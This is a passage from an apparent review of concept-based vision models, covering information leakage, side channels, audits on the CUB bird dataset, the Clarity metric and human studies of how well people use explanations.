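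Researchers call both problems leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it by comparing the true value of a concept, Cᵢ, with the model's representation of it, Ĉᵢ. The representation leaks information about the label Y if

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y),

and it leaks information about another concept, Cⱼ, if I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

A single concept score can leak information about the label beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose that 20 of 200 equally common species have blue crowns. Knowing whether a bird has a blue crown provides 0.47 bits of information about its species. Now suppose the model always gives indigo buntings a score of 0.91, blue jays 0.92, and each of the other 18 blue-crowned species its own value above 0.8. The score then provides 0.90 bits. A reader who sees 0.91 learns only that the crown is probably blue, but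 a flexible label predictor can identify the species from the exact score.

### Concepts that make no difference

In some recent models, the choice of concepts hardly affects accuracy. The cause is the linearity problem described earlier, in which the concept matrix and the label matrix merge into an ordinary linear probe. Tapli and colleagues find this problem in Label-free CBM and other models. Label-free CBM first trains its concept matrix to match a vision–language model's scores, but this doesn't prevent the problem because the label matrix can undo what the concept matrix did.

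Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the best linear probe scores buntings as 3h₁ + h₂. Let two nonsense concepts, "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud", have the scores h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. A classifier that gives "yeoxs" a weight of 2 and "mdacdbud" a weight of 1 also computes 3h₁ + h₂. It is therefore exactly as accurate as the probe, even though its explanations use meaningless concepts.

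Tapli and colleagues used random strings as concepts, and their linear models stayed above 85% accuracy in the same way. They used 2,500 strings, more than the 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50's representation, so the concept layer had enough dimensions to preserve all the information in that representation.

With a non-linear step added to stop the matrices from merging, replacing relevant concepts with random words lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, and the results varied more from run to run.

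This shows that the choice of concepts now affects accuracy. But the model with random words still classified more than half of the images correctly, whereas guessing would get 1% right. A vision–language model assigns even a meaningless string a position in its space of images and text, and an image's similarity to that position depends on what the image shows. Thousands of such similarities can describe an image quite well. A non-linear encoder therefore prevents one way of ignoring the concepts, but doesn't ensure that each score measures the concept it is named after.

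### Side channels and concept embeddings

Some designers deliberately let information bypass the concepts because their list of concepts is too short for the task. They add a side channel of unnamed features that go directly to the label predictor. In one simple version, the model computes a score for each label from the concepts, then adds a correction computed from the image.

A concept embedding model builds the side channel into the concepts themselves. For each concept i, the network computes a probability pᵢ and two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". It mixes the vectors according to the probability,

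vᵢ = pᵢ · vᵢ(present) + (1 − pᵢ) · vᵢ(absent),

and a label predictor receives all the mixed vectors. In the version that Saralajew and colleagues trained on CUB, there were 112 concepts with 16 numbers each. The label predictor therefore received 1,792 numbers, while a reader would see 112 probabilities.

The network computes both vectors from the photograph, so they differ from image to image. An indigo bunting and a blue jay may both have a probability of 1 for "blue crown" and still have different "blue crown" vectors. If a person corrects the probability from 0 to 1, the model switches from the "absent" vector to the "present" one, which can change the prediction in a sensible way. But the new vector can still contain information about the bill, the background or the species as a whole.

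*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) develops scores for the two kinds of leakage defined above. It finds that concept embedding models leak information between concepts, in addition to the label information that their design deliberately lets through.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They run the model once as usual and once in "bottleneck mode", in which the side channel's contents don't depend on the image and can, for example, be drawn from values seen across the training set. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which both runs give the same prediction. If disabling the side channel changes the prediction for 400 of 1,000 images, the score is 60%. That would be poor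 on a yes/no task, where two unrelated predictions often agree by chance.

They tested several designs on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labelled attributes, and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digit task, where the concepts contain everything needed for the answer and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them. A model may rely on a side channel simply because nothing in its training discourages it.

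Debot and Marra therefore added a penalty for disagreement between the two modes. In one experiment, a linear model classified faces as young or not. Without the penalty, many of its largest weights were on unnamed features. With it, the large weights moved to concepts such as grey hair, which made the model much more readable, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. On harder tasks the penalty lowered accuracy more, so the designer had to choose how much accuracy to give up for readability.

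The score is limited because it assumes that the concepts themselves are readable. A model with no side channel scores 100% even if its "blue crown" output detects buntings rather than blue crowns.

### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

The audit by Saralajew and colleagues tests for both problems on CUB. They start from a classifier that reached 37.5% accuracy when given the annotators' true concept labels for each photograph. Widely used concept models exceed 70% on the same 112 concepts, so they must use information from elsewhere or visual details that yes-or-no labels don't record.

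The researchers first checked for a bypass by freezing each trained model and fitting a linear probe to its concept scores alone. The bypass gap is the difference between the probe's accuracy and the model's own. They trained each model once with CUB's usual concept labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, and once with the annotators' labels for individual photographs.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy (%) | Accuracy from concept scores alone (%) | Bypass gap (points) |
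|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 7.2 |
| Joint concept bottleneck | Per species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 3.6 |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 15.3 |
| Joint concept bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 1.0 |

The embedding model uses more than its displayed scores. When the probe received the embedding vectors instead, its accuracy rose to 75.0% with species-level labels and 68.6% with photograph-level ones, close to the model's own. The ordinary bottleneck's smaller gaps may not indicate a bypass, because its label predictor was trained together with the backbone, whereas the probe was trained on finished scores.

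With species-level labels, the bypass accounts for only a few points. A probe using only the embedding model's scores still reaches 69.7% accuracy, far above 37.5%, so most of the unexplained information must be in the scores themselves. Rounding the scores to yes or no, a common remedy for leakage, lowered the probe's accuracy only to 69.5%.

Rounding fails here because each species has its own list of 112 answers. A network that recognises the species by any means can output that list and achieve high concept accuracy without using the wings or beak. The embedding model matched 94.9% of the species-level labels, although a perfect observer who reported only what annotators saw in each photograph would match about 82%. When the researchers compared the same model's scores with the annotators' labels for individual photographs, its concept accuracy was 81.2%, which is about what a model would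 achieve by always outputting the correct species' list.

#### Smaller patches and joint training

To learn how species information gets into the concept scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that differed in only a few respects. Each model compares features from different positions in the image with a learned vector for each concept, and keeps the highest similarity as the concept's score. They replaced the ResNet-50 backbone with BagNets, whose features depend only on small patches. They usually trained the models on concept labels alone, then measured how accurately a linear probe could identify the species from the frozen scores.

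| Backbone | Patch width | Trained on | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | Concepts | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | Concepts | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | Concepts | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | Concepts | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6 | 55.0 |

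Replacing the ResNet-50 with a backbone limited to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores came from outside the local patch. Some of that information may have been legitimate, since a person also needs to see more than 33 pixels to judge a bird's shape or the pattern across its wing. Changing the backbone can also alter more than the patch size, and the researchers didn't test every combination of settings. The 29-point drop is therefore a rough guide to how much wider context matters, and leakage may account for only part of it.

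The effect of joint training is easier to interpret because the backbone stayed the same. When the model also trained on species labels, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. If training had improved the concept detectors, both figures should have risen. Instead, the concept scores became more useful for identifying species even though they described the birds less accurately.

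The magnitude of the scores may also matter. In a separate test on a standard concept model, the researchers scaled both the image features and the concept weights to length 1, so that only their directions counted. Concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. This suggests that the length of the feature vector, which corresponds to no named concept, carried much of the information about the species.

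#### Do the scores respond to the right part of the bird?

With 33-pixel patches, the model's species accuracy is 43%, close to the 37.5% that the true labels support. Each score comes from one patch, so the researchers could check where it came from, and often it was the wrong place. The similar accuracies are therefore not enough to show that the model's scores contain only what the concept names express.

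A score counted as well located if its patch was within about 34 pixels of the annotated body part. With species-level labels, this was true of 80% of scores for concepts about the head, 18% for the body and 1% for the tail. A bird's head reveals a lot about its species, and every photograph of a species has the same labels, so a model can predict the colour of a belly or tail quite well from the head. Training with photograph-level labels gave 59% for the head, 46% for the body and 8% for the tail. This is a clear improvement for the body, but most tail scores still came from patches away from the tail.

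In a second test, which also works on models without local patches, the researchers blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the BagNet-33 model, whose scores range from −1 to 1, blurring the described part lowered the score by 0.437, compared with about 0.08 for a random area. In the concept embedding model, whose scores range from 0 to 1, the drops were 0.034 and 0.017. Yet blurring the described part changed the embedding model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone comparing its concept scores before and after would see almost no difference and could not tell why the prediction had changed.

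Both tests are relevant to interventions. If a "brown tail" score is based on the bird's head, a birdwatcher who corrects it after looking at the tail is changing a number that the label predictor uses as evidence about the head. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test interventions directly, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The audit is also limited to a single dataset with noisy labels, and 37.5% is a reference point rather than a ceiling. Hiding the labels that annotators were unsure about didn't raise the figure, though this removed useful information along with the noise. But it would take a lot of unrecorded detail to get from 37.5% to over 70%, and the location and blurring tests don't depend on the reference figure. Together, these results are strong evidence that much of the models' accuracy on CUB comes from something other than visible, named concepts.

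### Concepts from vision–language models

CUB has human concept labels, but most newer models get theirs from a vision–language model, and those labels may be wrong. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) gave several of these models the datasets' own lists of concepts and compared their outputs with the reference labels.

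Agreement varied widely across models and datasets. On birds, Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, had a precision of 0.97 (the share of reported concepts that are correct) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of true concepts that the model finds). CLIP scored 0.53 and 0.58. On celebrity faces, the best annotator was LLaVA, a chat model that accepts images, with 0.69 and 0.67. On Shapes3D, whose concepts are basic colours and shapes, CLIP scored only 0.32 and 0.30. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes are too unlike the photographs these systems learned from.

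Some models predicted well even though their concepts were inaccurate. The Shapes3D task was to detect a particular red object. A concept bottleneck trained on the true concepts scored 0.99 out of 1 for the task and 0.99 for its concepts, while Label-free CBM scored 0.96 for the task but only 0.31 for its concepts. Random concept scores should get about 0.5, so a value as low as 0.31 is hard to interpret exactly, but the model evidently didn't find the red object by detecting the colours and shapes its concepts are named after.

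The same study proposes a test for leakage that doesn't depend on the model's own label predictor. The test sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. It then trains one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for them, and repeats this with more and more concepts. If having big lips barely predicts a celebrity's label but the model's "big lips" score predicts it well, the score must contain other information about the label. The final measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average advantage of the classifier trained on scores across all the sets of concepts.

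On the faces, where the task was to predict gender, leakage ranged from 0.41 for an ordinary concept bottleneck to 0.99 for a model trained on LLaVA's answers. On CUB it was 0.10 for the ordinary bottleneck and at most 0.02 for the others, which seems to contradict the audit. The difference is probably due to the baselines. Debole and colleagues compare the scores with concept labels that are sufficient to identify every species, so a model's scores can hardly identify species better. Saralajew and colleagues compare them with what annotators saw in each photograph, which identifies far fewer species. A low leakage figure on CUB can therefore mean that the labels already identify the species, and doesn't show that the model looked at the right features.

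### Clarity: precision as well as accuracy

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a single number that falls when a model buys accuracy with wrong concepts. It combines the classification accuracy A with two other quantities. Sparsity, S, is the share of concepts that the model leaves inactive for an image. Precision, P, is the share of active concepts that annotators also marked as present. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

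Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A).

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if any of its parts is low. A model that scores 0.9 on sparsity and accuracy but 0.1 on precision has an ordinary average of 0.63 and a Clarity of only 0.25.

The table shows four of their models on CUB, all using the same large CLIP backbone. Two get their concept scores from detectors trained on human labels, and two from CLIP's comparison of images with concept names. The models use two methods to switch off concepts. The "Bernoulli" method learns a probability that each concept should be active, and the "ℓ0" method penalises the number of active concepts.

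| Concept scores from | Method | Accuracy (%) | Active concepts (of 312) | Precision (%) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detectors | Bernoulli | 77.5 | 11 | 53.8 | 0.72 |
| Trained detectors | ℓ0 | 80.0 | 49 | 33.9 | 0.56 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4 | 14 | 18.2 | 0.38 |
| CLIP | ℓ0 | 83.2 | 51 | 15.3 | 0.33 |

The two Bernoulli models differ by about 1 point in accuracy, but about half of one model's concepts are correct, compared with fewer than a fifth of the other's. The most accurate model has the worst concepts. In two examples that Panousis and Marcos show, annotators had marked 28 and 30 of the 312 concepts as present, so choosing concepts at random would give a precision of 9 or 10%. CLIP's precision of 15% isn't much better, yet the model built on CLIP correctly identifies five out of six birds.

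These figures also show why the usual measure of concept accuracy can mislead, since it counts every absent concept that a model correctly leaves out. About 90% of concepts are absent from a typical photograph, so a model that reported no concepts would be about 90% accurate. One of the CLIP models has a concept accuracy of 88.2% but a precision of 17.5%.

Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to look at the active concepts for 30 images each and judge whether the model had classified the image correctly. Average trust in each model correlated strongly with Clarity (0.97) and with precision alone (0.94), but slightly negatively with classification accuracy. The study supports measuring precision, but the small difference between 0.97 and 0.94 is weak evidence for the Clarity formula.

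Clarity can miss leakage because it checks whether an active concept is present in the photograph, but not whether the model detected it in the right place. A network that recognised an indigo bunting by its bill and then listed typical bunting features could score well. Annotation errors can also lower the precision of a model that detects concepts correctly. Clarity is most useful for exposing models whose concepts are plainly wrong, and other models still need tests such as blurring.

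### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. If an animal dataset has no concept for scales, a model limited to the listed concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles. Few real datasets have a complete list of concepts, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows which concepts a future task will require. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on CUB with fewer concepts, performance fell most in those that limited leakage most, such as independently trained bottlenecks.

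He calls leakage benign if it helps the model predict the label without making it less responsive to corrections. To encourage this kind, he trains the model to predict the right label after someone has set every concept to its true value, so the leaked information has to be useful alongside correct concepts. If a radiologist told a model with benign leakage that an X-ray shows bone spurs, the model would use that correction along with anything it can see in the image that isn't on its list of concepts.

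This is a good reply to the claim that leakage necessarily ruins interventions, but it is less convincing as a defence of readability. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond strongly to corrections and still take much of its information from a side channel. If correcting "blue crown" reliably changes the answer, we know the crown score matters, but we don't know what else affects the answer.

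Espinosa Zarlenga answers that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete. But this seems to confuse explaining the model's prediction with explaining the correct label. A strict bottleneck with no concept for scales may call a lizard a mammal. Its concepts won't explain what makes an animal a reptile, but they will still explain why the model gave the wrong answer, because it used nothing else. With leakage, the model is more likely to be right, but a reader can no longer account for the answer from the concepts. Which is better depends on whether the user mainly wants to correct the model or to check its reasoning.

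Leakage is a risk even for corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it can severely weaken interventions when new images differ from the training data, and that it may let the label predictor exploit accidental patterns. He regards such shortcuts as a general problem of deep networks. That is true, but people often choose a concept model because they hope to see its shortcuts, and leaked information hides them.

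Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is useful on CUB, where the concepts are clearly incomplete, but they want researchers to identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts. A designer could then report, for example, that a model is 77% accurate and that its displayed scores account for 70 of those percentage points. Users could then decide whether the remaining 7 points are worth having.

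### Removed or moved?

On CUB, concept models appear to lose little accuracy because their scores, or the vectors behind them, carry information that the concept names don't express. When the researchers restricted where that information could come from, species accuracy fell to 43%. Most of the trade-off is therefore a gap between the information the model uses and what a person can read, and this gap is larger than the small loss in accuracy suggests.

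The evidence doesn't show that this is inevitable, though. The digit task in Debot and Marra's experiments has a complete list of concepts, since the two digits determine their sum. With a neural network as the label predictor, a model could be highly accurate without its side channel. A reader could then trust that the answer came from the digits, but couldn't follow the network's calculation of the sum. A linear label predictor was easy to read but too simple for addition, so models that used one either relied on the side channel or became very inaccurate.

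A smaller example shows why. Suppose that the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. If a side channel supplies the signals "only the first is present" and "only the second is present", a linear predictor can add them to get the answer. The side channel then compensates for a weak predictor, even though the two concepts were enough to determine the answer.

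Debot and Marra removed the trade-off for the digit task. One of their models learns a set of logical rules and uses the side channel only to choose which rule to apply. After they changed how it learns the rules, it achieved near-perfect accuracy with almost no dependence on the side channel. This required rules simple enough to write down and a complete list of concepts, which nobody has yet produced for 200 species of birds in ordinary photographs.

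## How much can people take in from an explanation of a vision model?

An explanation can list exactly what a model used and still be too long for anyone to follow. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes an explanation that uses a weighted sum of 37 concepts to show why a classifier labelled a photograph "bedroom". A bed adds 4.2 to the score, a coffee table would subtract 1.5, and the list also includes blinds, trays, bowls and a flower, which hardly affects the score. The researchers also tested how many concepts people can use.

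### Eight, 16 or 32 concepts

They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Most participants knew little about machine learning. Each task showed a photograph of a place, a list of concepts, and explanations for four possible scenes. An explanation gave every concept a weight, as in this one for a golf course:

score = 3.71 + 2.61 (grass) + 1.85 (sky) + 1.03 (person) − 1.94 (building) − 1.75 (wall) − 0.87 (road).

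Participants ticked the concepts they could see, which set those concepts to 1 and left the others at 0. The computer added up the score for each scene, and participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. If a photograph shows only grass and sky, the golf course scores 8.17. If a participant overlooks the grass, it scores only 5.56, and another scene may score higher.

The researchers used only photographs for which the true concepts gave the highest score to the scene the model had predicted, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have been right every time. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each scene and no concepts.

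| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photograph (seconds) | Share of present concepts that people ticked (%) | Model's output predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 | – | 60.0 |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the model's scene had the highest score given the concepts participants had ticked; it doesn't show their own answers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

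People shown 32 concepts took more than two and a half times as long as people shown eight, missed more of what was in the photograph, and predicted the model's behavior no better. They spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept, compared with 2.2 seconds for people shown eight. The example photographs worked almost as well as any of the concept lists and took the least time.

In the second part of the study, participants saw a chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's predictions. Longer explanations matched more often. Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts, with 28% choosing 8, 33% choosing 16 and 21% choosing 32. Only 6% chose 64, and the remaining 12% chose 4.

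### Is 32 an upper bound?

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts. Their results are good evidence against explanations with hundreds of concepts, but they don't show that the limit is 32.

Nobody did the ticking task with 64 concepts, so the performance results can't show what happens beyond 32. Within the tested range, most of the fall in recognition came between 8 and 16 concepts, and the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed. From these results alone, one might set the limit at eight. The number 32 comes mainly from the preference question, though the median choice there was 16. Each option in that question was double the one before, so a participant who preferred 45 concepts couldn't choose that number.

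The preferences also depend on the chart. One participant chose 16 concepts because longer explanations matched the model only slightly more often. If 64 concepts had matched it far more often than 16, more people might have accepted the longer list.

The groups were also small. If the spreads that Ramaswamy and colleagues report measure variation between participants, the difference in recognition between 8 and 32 concepts is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The difference between 16 and 32 could easily be chance, and so could the advantage of 8 concepts over example photographs.

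Two features of the design make the effect of length hard to isolate. People with 32 concepts saw five photographs instead of ten, because the full set had made the study too long and overwhelming. They had less time to get tired, which probably made 32 concepts look better than they would have with ten photographs. The longer lists also contained different concepts. One 32-concept list begins with walls, sky, floors and trees, but later includes buckets, pedestals and awnings. People may have missed these later concepts because they are rarer and often smaller, rather than because the list was long.

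Ramaswamy and colleagues expect the recognition results to hold for people who know more about machine learning, since the task only requires recognising things in photographs. They think preferences may differ, because a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation. Knowledge of the subject could matter more than knowledge of machine learning. Anyone can recognise a sofa, but "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a skin image mean something only to people with medical training. A lay reader might take in fewer than eight such concepts, while a dermatologist might take in many more.

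The task also differs from how people usually read a concept model. Participants had to check every concept and compare four scenes, though the computer did the arithmetic. A birdwatcher using a concept bottleneck usually sees the model's own scores for one species and can start with the largest contributions. In the earlier great grey shrike example, four concepts made up 97% of the total. A model with many concepts can therefore still give short explanations if a few of them make up most of the total.

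### Where designers get their limits

Many designers set limits well below 32, and five is a common choice. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) showed people the five concepts that contributed most to each prediction, leaving out any that contributed less than 1%. They say the 1% threshold is meant to remove numerical artefacts, but they give no reason for the number five when they describe the display, so five looks like a convention.

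Some limits on the number of concepts have a technical purpose. Karadag and colleagues describe the number of effective concepts in VLG-CBM, one of the models compared earlier, as a tool for studying leakage. A model that uses fewer concepts has fewer channels through which information about the label can leak, so a designer might want a short list even if nobody was going to read it.

Panousis and Marcos do cite human data. They credit Ramaswamy and colleagues with driving the development of sparse concept models by showing that users prefer "a handful of concepts per explanation". But some of the sparse models they list are older than that study, including one from a 2020 paper that Marcos co-wrote, and 60% of the study's participants chose 16 concepts or more, which is more than a handful.

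Their Clarity score also gives little weight to the length of an explanation. It measures sparsity as the share of available concepts that are inactive, so it depends on the total number of concepts. Their best bird model uses about 11 of 312 concepts and has a Clarity of 0.72. If it used 49 and everything else stayed the same, its Clarity would fall only to 0.69. If it used 475 concepts from a list of 4,751, the length of one list mentioned earlier, its Clarity would be 0.70 because 90% of the list would be inactive, even though no one could read 475 concepts for each photograph. The number of concepts a person has to read is a better measure than the share that is inactive.

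Research on working memory doesn't show how many concepts people can check in a photograph, so it doesn't justify a limit of five to ten. George Miller's well-known 1956 estimate was that people can hold about seven items in mind, but an explanation stays on the screen, so nobody has to remember it. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people didn't have to combine the concepts in their heads either. Their difficulty was noticing the concepts in the photograph, and they missed more than a quarter of those present even when the list had only eight.

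An explanation with room for only a few concepts should at least use ones that the model can detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on the features of a small ResNet. They scored the classifiers with normalised average precision, which allows fair comparisons between common and rare categories and reaches 100% for a perfect detector. On CUB, the median score was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. For one scene, "bathroom", every concept in the explanation (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door) was harder to detect than the bathroom itself, so the model probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by these objects. A short list of such concepts would be easy to read but would misrepresent how the model works.

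### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

The largest set of experiments on this question, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), is older than most of the concept models discussed here. It consists of 19 studies with 950 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The studies tested four kinds of explanation: GradCAM's heat maps, BagNet's heat maps, ProtoPNet's matched image parts, and ProtoTree's decision tree of prototypes.

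In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the category names so that people had to rely on the explanation. The table shows the share of predictions that people believed.

| Explanation | Photographs | Believed when right (%) | Believed when wrong (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Birds | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
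| BagNet | Birds | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
| GradCAM | ImageNet | 70.8 | 55.2 | 15.6 |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

In these studies, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whatever the explanation. With a perfectly informative explanation, they would believe every right prediction and no wrong ones. Each study had only 50 participants, so the smallest differences could easily be due to chance.

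Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in incorrect predictions. The first task can't show that explanations create this trust, because no group judged the predictions without them. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the category names were hidden. People may accept most of what a computer tells them with or without a heat map. The results do show that these explanations did little to help people reject errors, which is a serious problem even if the explanations didn't increase trust.

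In the second task, people saw four possible answers for each photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. When the model was right about a bird, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25%. When the model was wrong, their accuracy fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

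The researchers also asked people which answer the model had chosen, and the results help to explain GradCAM's collapse. With GradCAM, people identified the model's answer 53.6% of the time even when that answer was wrong. The heat maps often showed which answer the model preferred, so people who followed them gave that answer whether or not it was correct. This is useful for predicting what a model will do, but it doesn't help anyone catch its mistakes.

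BagNet had an advantage in principle, because its heat maps are exact and people only had to find the one with the most red. They found it 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps for the model's leading categories looked too similar to tell apart. An explanation can therefore be completely faithful to the model and still be unreadable if the difference that decides the answer is too small to see.

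The prototype models had a different problem, which was that people couldn't follow why a model matched two image patches. People's ratings of how similar two image parts were had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores. In a separate test, 86.5% of answers about a simple decision tree were correct, so the participants understood how a tree works. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that noise and compression could cause misleading matches in ProtoPNet, and these ratings suggest that people also disagree with prototype models' similarity scores for ordinary photographs.

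The researchers had already simplified both models. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and takes up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants decided only the last two. ProtoPNet's display left out most of the technical details. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* objects that this changed what people were judging. HIVE separated the prototypes by class and hid their similarity values, which is the opposite of how many prototype models classify an image. It also asked for finely graded ratings, which people use differently. The objection is fair, and the results for prototypes may partly reflect the display. But the full explanation had been too much for people in the pilot studies, so restoring the missing details might not have helped.

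Participants still wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate an unexplained model would have to be before they would switch to it from the explained one. The average answer was 6.2% for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2% for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9% for a self-driving car. Most of the accuracy gaps on ImageNet in earlier sections are smaller than these margins, so by these standards people would accept the loss. However, the explanations had just done little to help participants find errors, and their ratings of how well they understood the method fell slightly once they saw their own results.

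### Human studies of newer concept models

Since 2025, researchers have tested explanations from newer concept models on people, mostly by asking whether the explanations seem good. Karadag and colleagues collected 2,700 judgements, mainly from students, with three people judging each of 900 comparisons. For each photograph, participants compared explanations from two of three models (Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite) and chose the more useful one or called them equal.

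All three agreed on only 31.4% of the comparisons, and two of the three agreed on another 56.4%. All three would have agreed 11% of the time if they had chosen at random between the first explanation, the second and a tie. People evidently share some idea of what makes a good explanation, but they often disagree about particular cases. A few attractive examples in a paper are therefore weak evidence that other people would find the model easy to understand.

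Because human judgements are slow to collect, Karadag and colleagues then had five AI models that accept images rate each explanation from 1 to 9, and rescaled the summed ratings to run from 0 to 1. Where people had preferred one explanation to the other, the combined ratings agreed with them 70.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to 83.3% where the human judges were unanimous. The table gives the results on CUB.

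| Concept model | Explanation score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.71 | 76.9 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.59 | 75.8 |
| CBM-Suite | 0.49 | 86.7 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.49 | 74.3 |
| V2C-CBM | 0.31 | 83.0 |

The two most accurate models don't have the best explanations, and V2C-CBM has by far the worst. The table doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, these models lose by being interpretable, because it includes no matched unconstrained models. CaBM's first place also needs some caution. This model, which describes the image in a caption and classifies the text, was not in the human study, so nobody checked whether the AI judges agree with people about its explanations. Three of the researchers behind the ranking also helped design CaBM.

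The judges knew the correct category but couldn't see the model's calculations, so they could assess only whether the concepts fitted the photograph and the answer. They couldn't have detected leakage, and Karadag and colleagues say that a high rank doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

The same limitation applies to Gong and colleagues' test of PCBM-ReD, the model that describes CLIP's representation with a few phrases. Volunteers judged whether the explanations were visually identifiable, described the image faithfully, and had a clear causal relationship with the prediction. They could check the first two by looking, but they couldn't see what caused a prediction. The study also used only correctly classified photographs, so it couldn't show whether the explanations led people to accept mistakes.

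The trust study by Panousis and Marcos, described earlier, came closer to testing this, because people rated how likely each prediction was to be right, on a scale from −2 to 2. But the study reports trust as each model's average rating, which can't show whether people gave low ratings to wrong predictions and high ratings to right ones. A person who rated every prediction 1 would appear to trust the model moderately but would catch no errors.

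In the same data, trust was higher in models that used fewer concepts, with a correlation of 0.63, but trust correlated more strongly with precision. The number of concepts no longer helped to predict trust once the researchers controlled for Clarity. People may mind wrong concepts more than long lists, but this is tentative because the comparison covers only a few models and Clarity already includes sparsity.

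### What can people learn about a single unit?

The concepts in a concept model have names that people can read. In an ordinary network, someone has to work out what each unit responds to, usually by looking at images that activate it strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well this works for 767 units from nine models. In most of these models, a unit is one output channel of a layer.

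For each unit, people saw nine images that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. Thirty people did this task for each unit. The experiment collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks.

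When the 18 examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time. Assuming they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 60% of cases. They did worse with synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Neither larger models nor more training data made the units noticeably easier to understand. Accuracy on ImageNet varied from about 60% to 85%, but the human scores with real photographs stayed within a narrow range and showed no relation to accuracy. The newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. The study predates many current backbones, but it gives no reason to expect that larger or more accurate networks become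 easier to understand on their own.

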